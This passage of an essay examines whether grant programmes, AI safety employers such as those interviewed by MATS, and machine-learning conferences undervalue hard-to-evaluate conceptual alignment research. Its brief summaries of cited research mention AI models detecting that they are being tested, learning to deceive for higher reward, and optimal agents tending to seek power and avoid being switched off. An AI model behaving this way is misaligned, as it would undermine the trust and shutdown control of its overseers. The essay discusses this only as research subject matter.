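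The first of these is clearly theoretical and the third is not. The second starts from theory, but its success will depend on experiments with large models, so the theoretical share is either one-third or two-thirds. The full list of awards will contain many cases like this. A consistent rule would be to classify each project by what would show whether it had succeeded, and to report mixed projects separately. UK AISI chose the three examples to show variety, so they are weak evidence about the other 57. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced another award, which pays five researchers for two years to study whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them. This looks like experimental work.

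Even a perfect count of the awards couldn't show whether reviewers were biased. Suppose a programme received 800 applications and gave 20 of its 60 awards to theory. If 160 applications were theoretical, 12.5 per cent of them succeeded, against 6.25 per cent of the rest. If 400 were theoretical, 5 per cent succeeded, against 10 per cent of the rest. The panel could therefore have accepted theory at twice the rate of other work or at half the rate. Knowing the success rates wouldn't settle the question either, because they don't measure the quality of the proposals.

 

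Even the second panel could be fair, like the unbiased funder with a high bar in the earlier model, because a programme that funds 7 per cent of applicants also has a high bar. To detect bias, a researcher would need the rejected proposals, the reviewers' scores, and a separate estimate of each project's worth. Applicants can't supply much of this, because UK AISI gave unsuccessful ones no individual feedback. A rejected theorist would not know whether reviewers doubted the idea's relevance or only its tangible outputs.

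A second round might have allowed some comparison over time. UK AISI originally expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it plans other academic grants.

### Reviewers and novel proposals

Better evidence on how reviewers judge proposals comes from medicine. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 expert reviewers, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. The researchers measured novelty by looking for combinations of medical keywords that had not appeared in earlier publications.

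In a 2012 working paper on the same competition, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop. A penalty of this size matters when few proposals succeed. If it applied to the final ranking in a programme that funded the top 7 per cent, a proposal that deserved the 95th percentile would fall to about the 90th and miss out on funding.

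Random assignment makes the finding about expertise fairly secure, because the same proposal went to reviewers both near to its subject and far from it. The finding about novelty is less secure, because random assignment of reviewers couldn't vary how novel a proposal was. The researchers tried to control for quality, but the most novel proposals may still have been somewhat worse in ways they couldn't measure.

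Novelty is also different from low evaluability, since a new kind of experiment can be easy to judge and an essay can be hard to judge even when its arguments are familiar. The study gives a reason to expect a penalty for unfamiliar conceptual ideas, but not for conceptual work in general. UK AISI also made innovation one of its five criteria, which may have offset some of the penalty. If reviewers are harsher on subjects they know, Open Philanthropy's evaluators might have been stricter with proposals in the familiar areas they had encouraged.

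### Grants that tolerate early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied what happens after scientists receive funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biomedical researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first renewal. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually run for three to five years and support a specified project, and early failure makes renewal less likely. The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. It weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI investigators before their appointments.

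The HHMI investigators published an estimated 39 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. They also had more failures, with 35 per cent more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. They moved into new topics more often. One would expect these results if secure funding led people to take larger risks.

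HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, however, and may have spotted promise that their publication records didn't show. It gave them more money and prestige as well as more time, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from tolerance of failure. The Alignment Project's monthly payments and milestones look more like the NIH model, but that alone doesn't show that longer grants would double the number of important results in alignment.

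The HHMI investigators were already established scientists with their own laboratories. In Holmström's model, newcomers have the strongest reason to build a reputation quickly, and the study doesn't show whether a funder could choose the right newcomers to give five years of freedom. Biologists also get regular feedback from their experiments, so HHMI can review them after five years using results that other laboratories have tried to reproduce. A conceptual researcher with the same grant would have more time to think and to abandon bad ideas, but reviewers deciding on renewal might find the work almost as hard to judge as it was at the start.

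## What hiring managers told the MATS programme in 2024 and 2025

The MATS training programme has twice interviewed employers and funders about whom they want and how they choose. While a grant committee can judge a plan, an employer has to judge a person who may not yet have done the work that would show how good they are.

MATS pairs each participant with an established researcher for about three months. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 75 per cent of participants then stay on for about another six months. Of the 446 people who had taken part by then, about 80 per cent had found permanent work in AI safety, including some independent researchers living on grants.

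MATS held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 for its first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours each, and the interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025.

MATS chose the interviewees for both studies from its own knowledge of the field, so neither is a survey in the statistical sense, and it named none of them. In 2024 it reported what it called a distilled consensus. In 2025 John Teichman conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which he described as a synthesis of impressions. Readers can't tell how many people held a given view, or whether the same organisations took part both times. MATS also wants these employers to hire its participants,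 which gives it good reason to find out what the employers want but might also make it readier to believe that programmes like its own are useful.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The 2024 study sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments on current systems. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, are strong experimenters who work in fast cycles, using each result to choose the next test. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at communicating or managing people and projects. MATS put most of its own staff in this group.

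Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not quite the same as conceptual researchers. They differ from Iterators mainly in choosing their experiments on the basis of an original theory. The study gave much less attention to people whose theories have little connection to current AI systems. MATS believed there were few jobs or grants for these people, so the figures for Connectors probably overstate the demand for conceptual work.

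### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS summarised the interviews by ranking the two types of people that each kind of organisation most wanted.

| Organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
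| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

An individual team's needs can differ from the ranking. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager. MATS answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so an organisation can need a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators in total.

Few organisations wanted another Connector, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of such people didn't have very good ones.

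The last row of the table reflects what funders said, since independent researchers have no employer. Funders thought there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS inferred that funders would rather fund people who worked like Iterators. One reader asked whether funders were worried about spreading researchers over too many directions, but got no answer. That worry would explain the preference just as well as difficulty judging new agendas would.

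### Whether better judgement would have changed the demand

If employers would have hired few Connectors even if they had known exactly how good each candidate was, the difficulty of judging Connectors can't be the main reason they hired few.

Small organisations probably would have hired few Connectors. According to the study, most of these organisations formed around one Connector who wanted a team to pursue a particular vision. A second Connector with a different vision would have been of little use, however brilliant. Some interviewees said that even highly respected Connectors might not suit an organisation whose leaders didn't share their ideas. A few growing organisations had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and preferred to hire someone who would cooperate with the existing leadership.

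A founder's agenda can't be the whole explanation, though. Academic research groups usually have a leader with an agenda too, yet academics rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations did, while still mostly wanting Iterators. This also fits poorly with a simple evaluability explanation, because academics depend heavily on publications and so might be expected to care most about countable output. MATS attributed the higher rating to academics valuing work that connects today's language models to older ideas about artificial intelligence.

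The large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. One of the study's authors later recalled that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Connectors would make up 2 or 3 per cent of those hires. An employer with perfect judgement might want similar proportions, because one good idea can keep many experimenters busy.

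But the backlog only shows that Iterators would have had plenty to do. If the companies had built it up partly by favouring questions that experiments could settle, evaluability could have shaped their demand for staff before they advertised any jobs. The interviews provide no evidence either way, since MATS asked what staff the employers needed and didn't assess whether the employers were working on the right problems.

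The time it takes to train a Connector is a problem partly because of the cost and partly because progress is hard to evaluate. The study found that Connectors develop by reading widely and arguing at length with experienced researchers, who are busy and often hard to reach. Trainees produce few outputs along the way. Even an employer who knew that a trainee would succeed might refuse to pay for years of preparation, especially if the trainee could then leave. But employers don't know who will succeed, and without outputs they can't easily tell slow progress from none.

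MATS also found that Connectors were harder to recognise in advance than Iterators. It thought a programme could identify good Iterators from their publications, code and timed programming tests. For Connectors, the most widely accepted method was a series of conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks. A few interviewees believed general intelligence tests or programming scores would be enough, but most did not.

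This probably explains why employers would make an exception for a proven Connector. A record of good ideas makes the evidence about a candidate less noisy, so even an unbiased employer with a high bar would treat the proven candidate very differently from a newcomer who seemed equally clever. The exception therefore suggests that evaluability mattered, but it doesn't show that employers gave it too much weight.

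The interviews most clearly affected selection at MATS itself, which then planned to favour Iterators because they were "comparatively easy to identify, train, and place". Only the first reason is about evaluability. MATS also expected that many experienced Iterators would eventually fit roles meant for Connectors, and it thought that judging Connectors by their short-term outputs would harm their development.

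Many more MATS applicants wanted to do conceptual work as Connectors than employers wanted to hire. At least for these applicants, this doesn't fit well with the idea that newcomers, like Wentworth's Carol, flinch from conceptual problems before anyone judges them. But some of them may have wanted to produce big ideas without being ready to face a hard problem, which is roughly the complaint of the interviewee who had met too many people with poor ideas.

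### Jobs at organisations that don't exist yet

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations.

The objection is strong because Connectors often start organisations. Among the Connectors who had come through MATS, Kidd named Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and, with some hesitation, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. No employer would have advertised either job. Kidd also said that MATS had looked for interviewees at organisations that were hiring. Demand for new agendas comes mostly from funders, and those MATS spoke to in 2024 preferred established directions.

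MATS first posted the study on LessWrong as *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024). A critic argued that this title confused the jobs on offer with what it would take to solve alignment. Kidd replied that MATS was describing the job market, not saying which jobs ought to exist. MATS then changed the title to refer to the needs of safety teams.

Another commenter imagined a field with 10,000 interpretability researchers and ten people working on agent foundations. Nearly all the vacancies, grants and suggestions for further work would be in interpretability, and most researchers would call it the most promising direction whether or not it was. A training programme that supplied what employers asked for would preserve this imbalance.

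Kidd didn't think MATS had done this. It had supported several theoretical agendas, including those of Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and he saw no benefit in misleading newcomers about how few jobs there were in theory. The critic wanted funders to give promising young people up to three years to work on the central problems with little evaluation. Kidd doubted that money would be enough without mentors or a way to get useful feedback. His doubt about this remedy is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection that employers' vacancies are a poor guide to which research is missing.

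### References, work trials and papers

By late 2025, according to Teichman, many organisations had enough money to hire but too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Because a poor hire would waste a senior researcher's time, they became extremely selective and looked for people who could contribute almost immediately. The strongest evidence was their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague with an established reputation who had worked with them. Employers learned much more from this than from credentials, interviews or publications.

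The hiring managers interviewed gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. They wanted a known AI safety researcher to describe a candidate's research taste, speed, communication and independence in a standard format. Research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and projects of the right size, was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to find.

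Employers went to considerable trouble to learn about qualities that paper counts and other scores don't capture. A publication list is free and takes a minute to read, while a good reference takes months of someone else's attention. MATS had suggested in its 2024 study that of two postdocs at the same stage, the one with more papers or code of similar quality was the better Iterator. A reader objected that researchers can inflate both counts, and MATS agreed that it didn't want to rely too heavily on them.

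Papers still matter for getting into the field. Kidd advised job-seekers in 2026 that they needed an impressive piece of finished work as well as references from trusted people. Someone who had spent a year trying to clarify a concept might have an admiring mentor but no finished work. A referee may also admire someone mainly for producing experiments quickly. The finding about references is therefore evidence that employers don't simply count papers, but they could still be biased towards experimental researchers.

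In principle, good references should help conceptual researchers most. The earlier model of an unbiased judge can show this if each project stands for a candidate. Suppose that a former supervisor estimates each candidate's true value with an independent error of standard deviation 1, for both kinds of researcher. That falls between the model's errors of 0.5 for measurable work and 2 for conceptual work. An employer who combines both pieces of evidence and has a bar of 1 accepts these shares of candidates:

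| | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental researchers | 13% | 14% |
| Conceptual researchers | 1.3% | 9% |

A reference from a trusted referee makes conceptual researchers about seven times as likely to be hired, but makes almost no difference to experimental researchers, whose work already provides good evidence. An experimental researcher who knows nobody in the field can therefore rely on their results, while a conceptual researcher in the same position has very little chance of being hired.

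Such referees may also be scarcer for conceptual work. In 2024 Kidd said that agent foundations was particularly short of good mentors. In 2026 he said that Hubinger had probably done more than any other mentor to develop Connectors at MATS but didn't have time for the next programme. It is hard to get a mentor of any kind through MATS, which accepts about 7 per cent of those who complete an application to a particular mentor.

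Employers may also know less about a referee's accuracy than the model assumes. An employer can learn which referees to trust by hiring the people they recommend. If a recruit runs experiments, colleagues may know within months whether the praise was justified. With a conceptual researcher it could take years, and the colleagues might never agree. An employer may therefore have good reason to give less weight to a reference for a conceptual researcher, even if the referee is right.

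A network of referees can also pass on its members' opinions of which research matters. The LessWrong critic suggested that funders' decisions result from thousands of small remarks about what is and isn't important, though he said this assumption could be wrong. If he was right and employers behave similarly, a newcomer whose agenda the network considers unimportant would struggle to find a sponsor, even if nobody had compared their work with anyone else's.

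Employers disagreed about how long to observe a candidate. Some thought three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision. Others proposed four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but yield less research. Short trials would give outsiders more chances to earn a reference, but would favour people who can finish an experiment in a month over those who need several months to understand a problem.

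### Demand for Connectors once AI systems run the experiments

Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators at the end of 2025. But most of the people Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI systems would do more of the routine work of running experiments. If an AI agent could finish in an afternoon what took an Iterator a week, a company would clear its backlog sooner and have a greater need for people who could think of new things to test.

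Teichman's interviewees were already seeing some of this in software. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools than junior engineers because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted what the tools produced, and someone had to rewrite it later. This suggests that automation can make good judgement more valuable, although spotting bad code is much easier than spotting a bad theory of how AI systems form goals.

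When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste. Someone like that would still run experiments, or direct AI systems that ran them, so the interviewees weren't necessarily predicting a revival of pure theory.

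Kidd, MATS's co-director, gave little sign that hiring had changed when he described it in January 2026, only weeks after the interviews ended. He said of Connectors that "no one is hiring these people", and explained that the good ones were already well known and often ran their own organisations. He thought employers still wanted Iterators most. He also expected automation to raise demand, but mainly for a different group, Amplifiers, who he thought would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two.

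*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed three years of AI safety vacancies advertised by 80,000 Hours. Employers often wanted research skills alongside others, such as management, software engineering or policy. For leadership posts, they most often wanted management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered much less. This fits Kidd's view of Amplifiers better than it fits a boom in demand for Connectors. But it is weak evidence about a recent change, because the findings cover the three years as a whole. The analysis also sorted vacancies by skill, which makes Connectors hard to identify.

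The employers' two years don't end until late 2027. If demand for Connectors rises because experiments have become cheap, while employers are no better at judging original thinkers, that would suggest the companies' backlog explained more of the low demand in 2024 than evaluability did. But cheap experiments could also make Connectors easier to judge, since an employer could test many more of a candidate's ideas soon after hearing them. In that case, a rise in demand wouldn't show which explanation was right.

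## How machine-learning conferences judge conceptual alignment papers

A newcomer without a recommendation from someone employers trust needs finished work to show them. In machine learning, that usually means a paper at one of three annual conferences: NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Employers can easily count accepted papers, but a few reviewers must first judge each submission, in far less time than Open Philanthropy spent evaluating MIRI.

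### From submission to decision

The three conferences use much the same procedure. Authors submit a paper anonymously, several reviewers score it, and the authors reply. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In 2026 ICML gave reviewers four weeks. The authors could then reply, the reviewer could follow up, and the authors could answer once more, each in at most 5,000 characters. ICML wants area chairs who know several large parts of machine learning, so that they can judge a paper's importance against earlier work, but someone with that knowledge may still know little about alignment.

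ICLR received 19,809 submissions in 2026 and accepted 5,343, or 27 per cent, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. Authors withdrew 5,096. Submissions have grown much faster than the supply of good reviewers, as Su and Su note in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*.

ICML publishes the reviews of every paper it accepts, but publishes the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so outsiders see an uneven sample. ICLR also publishes reviews of the papers it rejects, so a fair study of how reviewers treat conceptual work would probably have to start with ICLR.

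### Instructions on theory and experiments

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS asked authors to label their main contribution as one of five types, and told reviewers to apply its criteria differently to each. It told reviewers of theory papers to look mainly at whether the claims are correct, and not to penalise a paper for having no experiments. Reviewers may also count a new definition or framework as significant if it helps people study something important. That rule is fairly generous to alignment theory, where much of the contribution often lies in the definitions.

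At NeurIPS, conceptual work fits best under "Concept & Feasibility", a category for highly original ideas too large to validate in one paper. Authors may support their claims with any mixture of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument. However, NeurIPS requires a high standard of significance and originality, and it expects the paper to include evaluations that suggest the idea's wider importance.

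A high bar for conceptual work isn't necessarily unfair, since the unbiased judge in the earlier model also needed a much stronger signal to accept it. But a reviewer penalizes an argument twice for being hard to check if they first discount it themselves and then apply the higher standard that the instructions require.

On ICML's main review form for 2026, reviewers give separate scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. A paper can be sound because of its theory or its experiments, and ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, which matches the distinction between correctness and relevance. Reviewers also give an overall score out of 6, and the wording of that scale favors experiments. A 6 requires "strong evaluation" and a 5 requires good-to-excellent evaluation. ICML gives limited evaluation as an example of what might hold a paper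 to a 4, and weak evaluation as a reason for a 2. Reviewers can read "evaluation" broadly enough to include a proof, but the word is harder to apply to an essay, so a reviewer who dislikes an essay can cite weak evaluation as a reason to reject it.

ICML also asks reviewers how confident they are. In principle, an area chair could use the answers to adjust less reliable scores towards the average. But the five confidence levels describe how well the reviewer knows related work and how carefully they checked the details. A reviewer can rate themselves highly on both without being able to tell whether a conceptual argument is right.

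### A theorem about seeking power

NeurIPS accepted alignment theory before it introduced these contribution types. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied an old informal worry that AI systems with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. It used Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. In these models, an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible.

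The proof is based on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on to any one of three lasting outcomes. Nobody knows its goal, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to earn the most reward. If the agent cares mainly about where it ends up, carrying on is optimal in three cases out of four, because it leads to more of the outcomes. Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to produce this tendency, and that many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

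A reviewer with the right mathematics could check the proof, but that would not settle whether it mattered for alignment, which people in the field were already debating. One critic warned against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if a leading conference accepted it. The critic also noticed that an earlier version had presented resource acquisition as established by the theorems, while a later version only conjectured it.

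In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the same theory. He still considered the post "correct in its narrow technical claims", but thought it practically irrelevant to alignment because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. He might have judged the paper less harshly than the post. By then NeurIPS had also accepted a successor, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption that agents are optimal and finds similar tendencies in a wider range of decision-makers.

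Even if Turner's later opinion is right, the reviewers didn't necessarily make a mistake, because a conference can reasonably publish a correct and original theorem that turns out not to help. But a funder who took the acceptance as evidence of relevance would have learned less than they thought. Mathematics can also make a paper look stronger than it is. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticized "mathiness", meaning mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying. Whether or not that applies to Turner and colleagues, a researcher with a conceptual argument may do better at a conference by attaching a theorem to it, even if the theorem doesn't address the part that readers doubt.

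### The same position paper at two conferences

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that artificial general intelligence, if trained like today's most capable models, could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward and could form goals that conflict with human interests. The paper contains no theorem, and reviewers could not test its main claim because such systems did not exist. ICLR accepted it in 2024, although Ngo, Chan and Mindermann called it a position paper.

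ICML had apparently rejected it the year before. The evidence is second-hand, from an unfriendly forum thread titled *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*. In a post quoted there, Ngo complained that ICML had called the paper's key concerns too "speculative", even though it allowed position papers. He also reported being told that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

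If Ngo quoted the decision fairly, this is the closest thing to a documented case of evaluability bias at a conference. According to the same thread, ICML's criteria at the time let reviewers judge a paper on how far its results had been objectively established "and/or" on its potential impact. Someone involved in the decision seems to have treated the first as required. But Ngo was a disappointed author and quoted only a few words from the reviews. The reviewers may also have thought the arguments were weak, which would be a good reason to reject a paper with no other support.

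The acceptance at ICLR doesn't show that ICML was wrong, either. Ngo and colleagues posted the first version in August 2022 and the eighth in May 2025, so ICLR may have seen a better paper. The two conferences might also have disagreed by chance.

Conferences accepted *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, but these two acceptances don't show that reviewers treat conceptual alignment papers fairly. People remember the two papers partly because conferences published them, and nobody knows how many comparable papers were rejected or never submitted.

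### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much chance affects its decisions. In 2014 its organisers had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 per cent.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

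The second committee would therefore have rejected half of the papers that the first accepted. Still, the two committees agreed on many more acceptances than the roughly 11 expected by chance. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and one committee would again have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had grown several times over between the experiments, apparently without making decisions much less consistent.

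In 2014, one committee accepted about one in six of the papers that the other had rejected, without any revision. It is therefore ordinary for a paper to be rejected and then accepted, as Ngo's was, and bias isn't needed to explain it.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, returned to it seven years later. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers. They also traced the rejected papers to where they eventually appeared, and found that those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of the value of conceptual work, for the same reasons that the earlier outcome test was hard to run.

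Research on other fields supports the same conclusion. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) analyses 52 experiments run inside working peer review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. Boudreau concludes that peer review is more reliable for filtering out unacceptable submissions than for finely ranking the better ones, but he doesn't think the evidence supports the common view that it is highly ineffective. Reviewers have to judge new knowledge using existing knowledge, so he expects them to be least certain about work at the frontier. He also expects specialists to disagree there because they notice different things, so their disagreement need not mean they are careless or biased.

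A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions needs reviewers to choose among acceptable papers as well as reject weak ones. As in the earlier model, this should hurt conceptual papers more than papers with clear results. But neither NeurIPS experiment reported separately on conceptual papers, so nobody has confirmed that reviewers disagree more about them.

Boudreau found that many interventions changed how authors or reviewers behaved but had little effect on reviewers' judgements, which depended mainly on who the reviewers were and what they knew. If that holds for machine learning, telling reviewers not to penalise theory for lacking experiments may achieve less than finding a reviewer who knows the theory. His experiments can't show whether peer review is fair to unusual work, because they had no independent measure of a submission's quality. He also points out that a submission's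 features tend to occur together. A conceptual alignment paper that lacks experiments may also cite blog posts, use unfamiliar terms and discuss machines that don't exist, and a reviewer might object to any of these.

### Position-paper tracks

In December 2023, some months after Ngo's complaint, ICML announced on a machine-learning mailing list that it would have a separate track for position papers (Wagstaff, 2023, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*). ICML explained that many important contributions didn't fit the format of a conventional research paper. No evidence links the new track to Ngo's case, though it seems to address his complaint fairly directly.

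ICML tells reviewers for its position paper track to judge mainly whether a paper makes a compelling case that deserves more attention, even if they disagree with it. On the 2026 form, they rate how well the paper supports its position and shows that the position is important, how likely it is to start a useful discussion, how clear it is, and how well it deals with related work. Papers must include a section on credible opposing views. A lack of experiments is no longer automatically a weakness.

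The track avoids the difficulty of judging conceptual work by using easier criteria. Reviewers can often tell whether an argument is clear and answers the obvious objections, even if they can't tell whether its conclusion is true. A well-argued paper with a false conclusion is therefore likely to be accepted. This is sensible for a conference that wants debate, but an employer can't learn much from an acceptance about whether a candidate's ideas are right.

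The rules also leave out some conceptual research. ICML defines a position paper as an argument about what should be done, and has reviewers flag any paper that describes new research without advocating a position. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) mostly explains how a kind of failure could arise. Hubinger and his colleagues could have added recommendations and stated one in the title, but that would not have improved the analysis.

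Machine-learning conferences accept some conceptual alignment papers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, an ICML 2026 position paper summarised by Papernotes, distinguishes three ideals that people call alignment: doing tasks reliably, behaving well in society, and not taking over. It argues that progress on one can undermine another, and makes five recommendations. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won an outstanding position paper award that year, according to the newsletter arxiviq, for a paper arguing that techniques developed for alignment, such as filtering what a model reads and writes, could serve state censors. The previous year's talks included *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, according to dblp's bibliography of the position paper track, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). All three papers are about the priorities or side effects of research, and none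 mainly explains how an AI system might come to have dangerous goals, but three papers are far too few to show what the track tends to accept.

NeurIPS opened its own track in 2025 and was much more selective. It received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 it fully considered, or 8 per cent, according to NeurIPS (2025). The main track accepted about a quarter of its submissions. The organisers of the new track wanted to give each accepted paper more attention and help its authors reach a wide public. They acknowledged rejecting excellent papers, some because readers needed specialised expertise to engage with them. That criterion would count against much conceptual alignment research, even when the research is sound.

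Such a low acceptance rate also leaves more to chance. Suppose that two committees agree as much as the NeurIPS committees did in 2014, and that their scores follow a normal distribution. If each accepts 8 per cent of submissions, the second will reject about 70 per cent of the papers that the first accepts, compared with 50 per cent at the 2014 acceptance rate. The real figure for the new track may well have been higher, since the organisers reported that reviewers were unsure what to expect from a position paper and that many failed to finish their reviews. The organisers also replaced the usual replies to reviewers with a survey of authors. They had good reasons, including research suggesting that authors can bully reviewers, and they read the answers. But authors lost the usual chance to correct misunderstandings, which Soares thought were the problem when advisers reviewed MIRI's papers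 one by one.

The organisers have since said that future tracks should aim to accept more papers. For 2026, NeurIPS planned to widen the track's scope and bring its acceptance standards closer to those of other tracks. It still screens out papers that belong elsewhere. In 2025 it rejected, without full review, papers whose "position" was that everyone should use the authors' new method, with benchmarks as evidence. In 2026 it asked all authors to explain why their paper didn't suit another track. These measures keep benchmark papers from crowding out arguments, but they might also disadvantage alignment papers that are half argument and half experiment.

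A newer problem is that almost anyone can produce a fluent argument with a language model. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers to be substantially human-written and received 969 of them. A detection program flagged 28 per cent of these as AI-written throughout, compared with 2 per cent of a sample from the track for evaluations and datasets. The organisers rejected 178 papers outright and said they would reject another 123 unless their authors proved that they had complied. Such programs make mistakes, and the organisers used stricter tests before rejecting any paper, but the difference between the tracks is large.

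Good prose used to be some evidence that an author had thought carefully, because it took effort to write. Reviewers of an experimental paper can also look at the data or code, but reviewers of a conceptual paper have little except the text. Conceptual papers therefore become harder to judge when polished text is easy to produce, and even an unbiased reviewer should give less weight to a paper that merely reads well.

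### Benchmark gains

*an alignment journal features and policies*, part of a proposal by alignment researchers for a new journal, says that machine-learning conferences put too much emphasis on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term conceptual understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on what the field values. The team read 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers line by line, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and noted every quality presented as a merit. They identified 59 such values. The most common was performance, followed by qualities such as generalisation, quantitative evidence and efficiency. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a societal need, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

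This supports the first half of the complaint, that influential papers emphasize results a reader can measure. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, because Birhane and colleagues chose heavily cited papers and didn't compare them with papers that the conferences had rejected. The sample also ends in 2019, before the conferences had much alignment research to judge. Even complete data on reviewers' preferences wouldn't show whether benchmark gains deserved the attention.

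Experimental papers aren't always easy to judge during review, either. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists prominent papers that other researchers later disputed. One, on protecting privacy by condensing training data, had won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. Reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, so they often have to decide whether a result is plausible, as they would with an argument. The advantage of experimental work may come mostly after publication, when someone who doubts the result can test it.

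Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, gives the fullest defence of relying on them in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts most of the standard criticisms. Thousands of researchers tune their models against the same test questions, so in theory the models should come to fit the quirks of the test, making their scores worthless. This problem should have been severe for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s.

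In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test in the same way as the original to check the published scores. Every model did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had been misleading about the models' accuracy. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old test also gained most on the new one. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Researchers who built on the top-ranked models were therefore building on real improvements.

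If he is right, reviewers who rewarded gains on ImageNet were following a crude rule that worked. The attribute that was easy to evaluate was a good guide to the important one, so giving it a lot of weight wasn't a bias. But finding that out took a second test, which Recht and colleagues could build because everybody agreed on what the models were supposed to do with a photograph. Alignment researchers often disagree about what a safety benchmark should measure.

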